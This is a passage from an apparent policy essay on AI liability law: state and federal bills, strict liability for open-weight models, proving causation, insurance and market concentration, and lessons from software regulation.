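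State law already lets people sue for negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, a California law has also required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't make developers pay for all the harm they cause. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) notes that some state laws from 2025 let people sue over particular AI harms, while many newer liability bills had not passed by January 2026.

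AI liability bills may get further in Congress in 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections, are preparing bills that would require independent testing and address company liability. To become law, the bills would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

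### Open models, proof and market power

Strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. Weil replies that customers who benefit from AI would accept higher prices to cover liability. This is plausible if every seller faces the same liability. But the argument leaves out benefits to people who aren't customers, and the developer of a free model may have no paying customers.

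Suppose a free model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the harm and receive little of the benefit. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Under the Future of Life Institute's model law, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from versions that other people had modified.

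A good argument for treating models with published weights strictly is that a developer can't take the weights back after people have copied them. A government could instead let developers publish the weights of models that pass a safety test, and subsidize the most useful models. The test would have to measure what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

Strict liability also doesn't remove the need to prove what caused the harm. If terrorists used an AI model to design a weapon, their victims would have to show which model it was and that it made a difference. The attackers might have used several models, or found the same instructions elsewhere. Tracing the cause is even harder when AI agents act through other companies' software. Weil accepts that lawsuits are unlikely to work for some harms, such as election interference.

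The victims also need courts to reach a decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most American injury lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so developers may learn little from them about what the law requires. It adds that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s made it hard for makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment to find affordable insurance. A clear statute could reduce this uncertainty, but nobody has the accident records needed to price the risk of a catastrophe.

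Liability and compulsory insurance could also strengthen the largest companies. A $3.4 billion premium might be affordable for a company worth $1 trillion but not for a new competitor. Kahn adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for mistakes in other companies' products may prefer to make those products itself.

Companies in a more concentrated industry might race less, and regulators would have fewer of them to inspect. But customers would have less choice, and one company's mistake could affect more people. Basing premiums on each model's danger would at least spare high premiums for small developers whose systems couldn't cause a catastrophe.

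### What carries over from software

Software makers used licenses to escape much of their liability, and American courts often treated software as a service, to which strict liability doesn't apply. Before a major AI accident happens, Congress could decide whether developers can use contracts to avoid liability and whether AI counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI, and the Future of Life Institute's model law would void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability.

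The example of default passwords suggests that simple safety standards could help too. A regulator could check, for example, whether a developer has confirmed that a model has no internet access before a hacking test, but it has no comparable way to check that a powerful model is aligned. Lam's combination of a minimum standard with partial liability is therefore a useful starting point, but the harm AI could do to strangers justifies more than partial liability wherever developers can pay.

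Disclosure laws could be more useful for AI than for cameras, because a record of AI near misses would help regulators and insurers estimate the risk of something worse. The law would have to punish concealment more heavily than accidents, or developers would save money by hiding them.

The timing of software regulation is harder to copy for AI. Britain's ban on default passwords took effect more than seven years after Mirai appeared. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.
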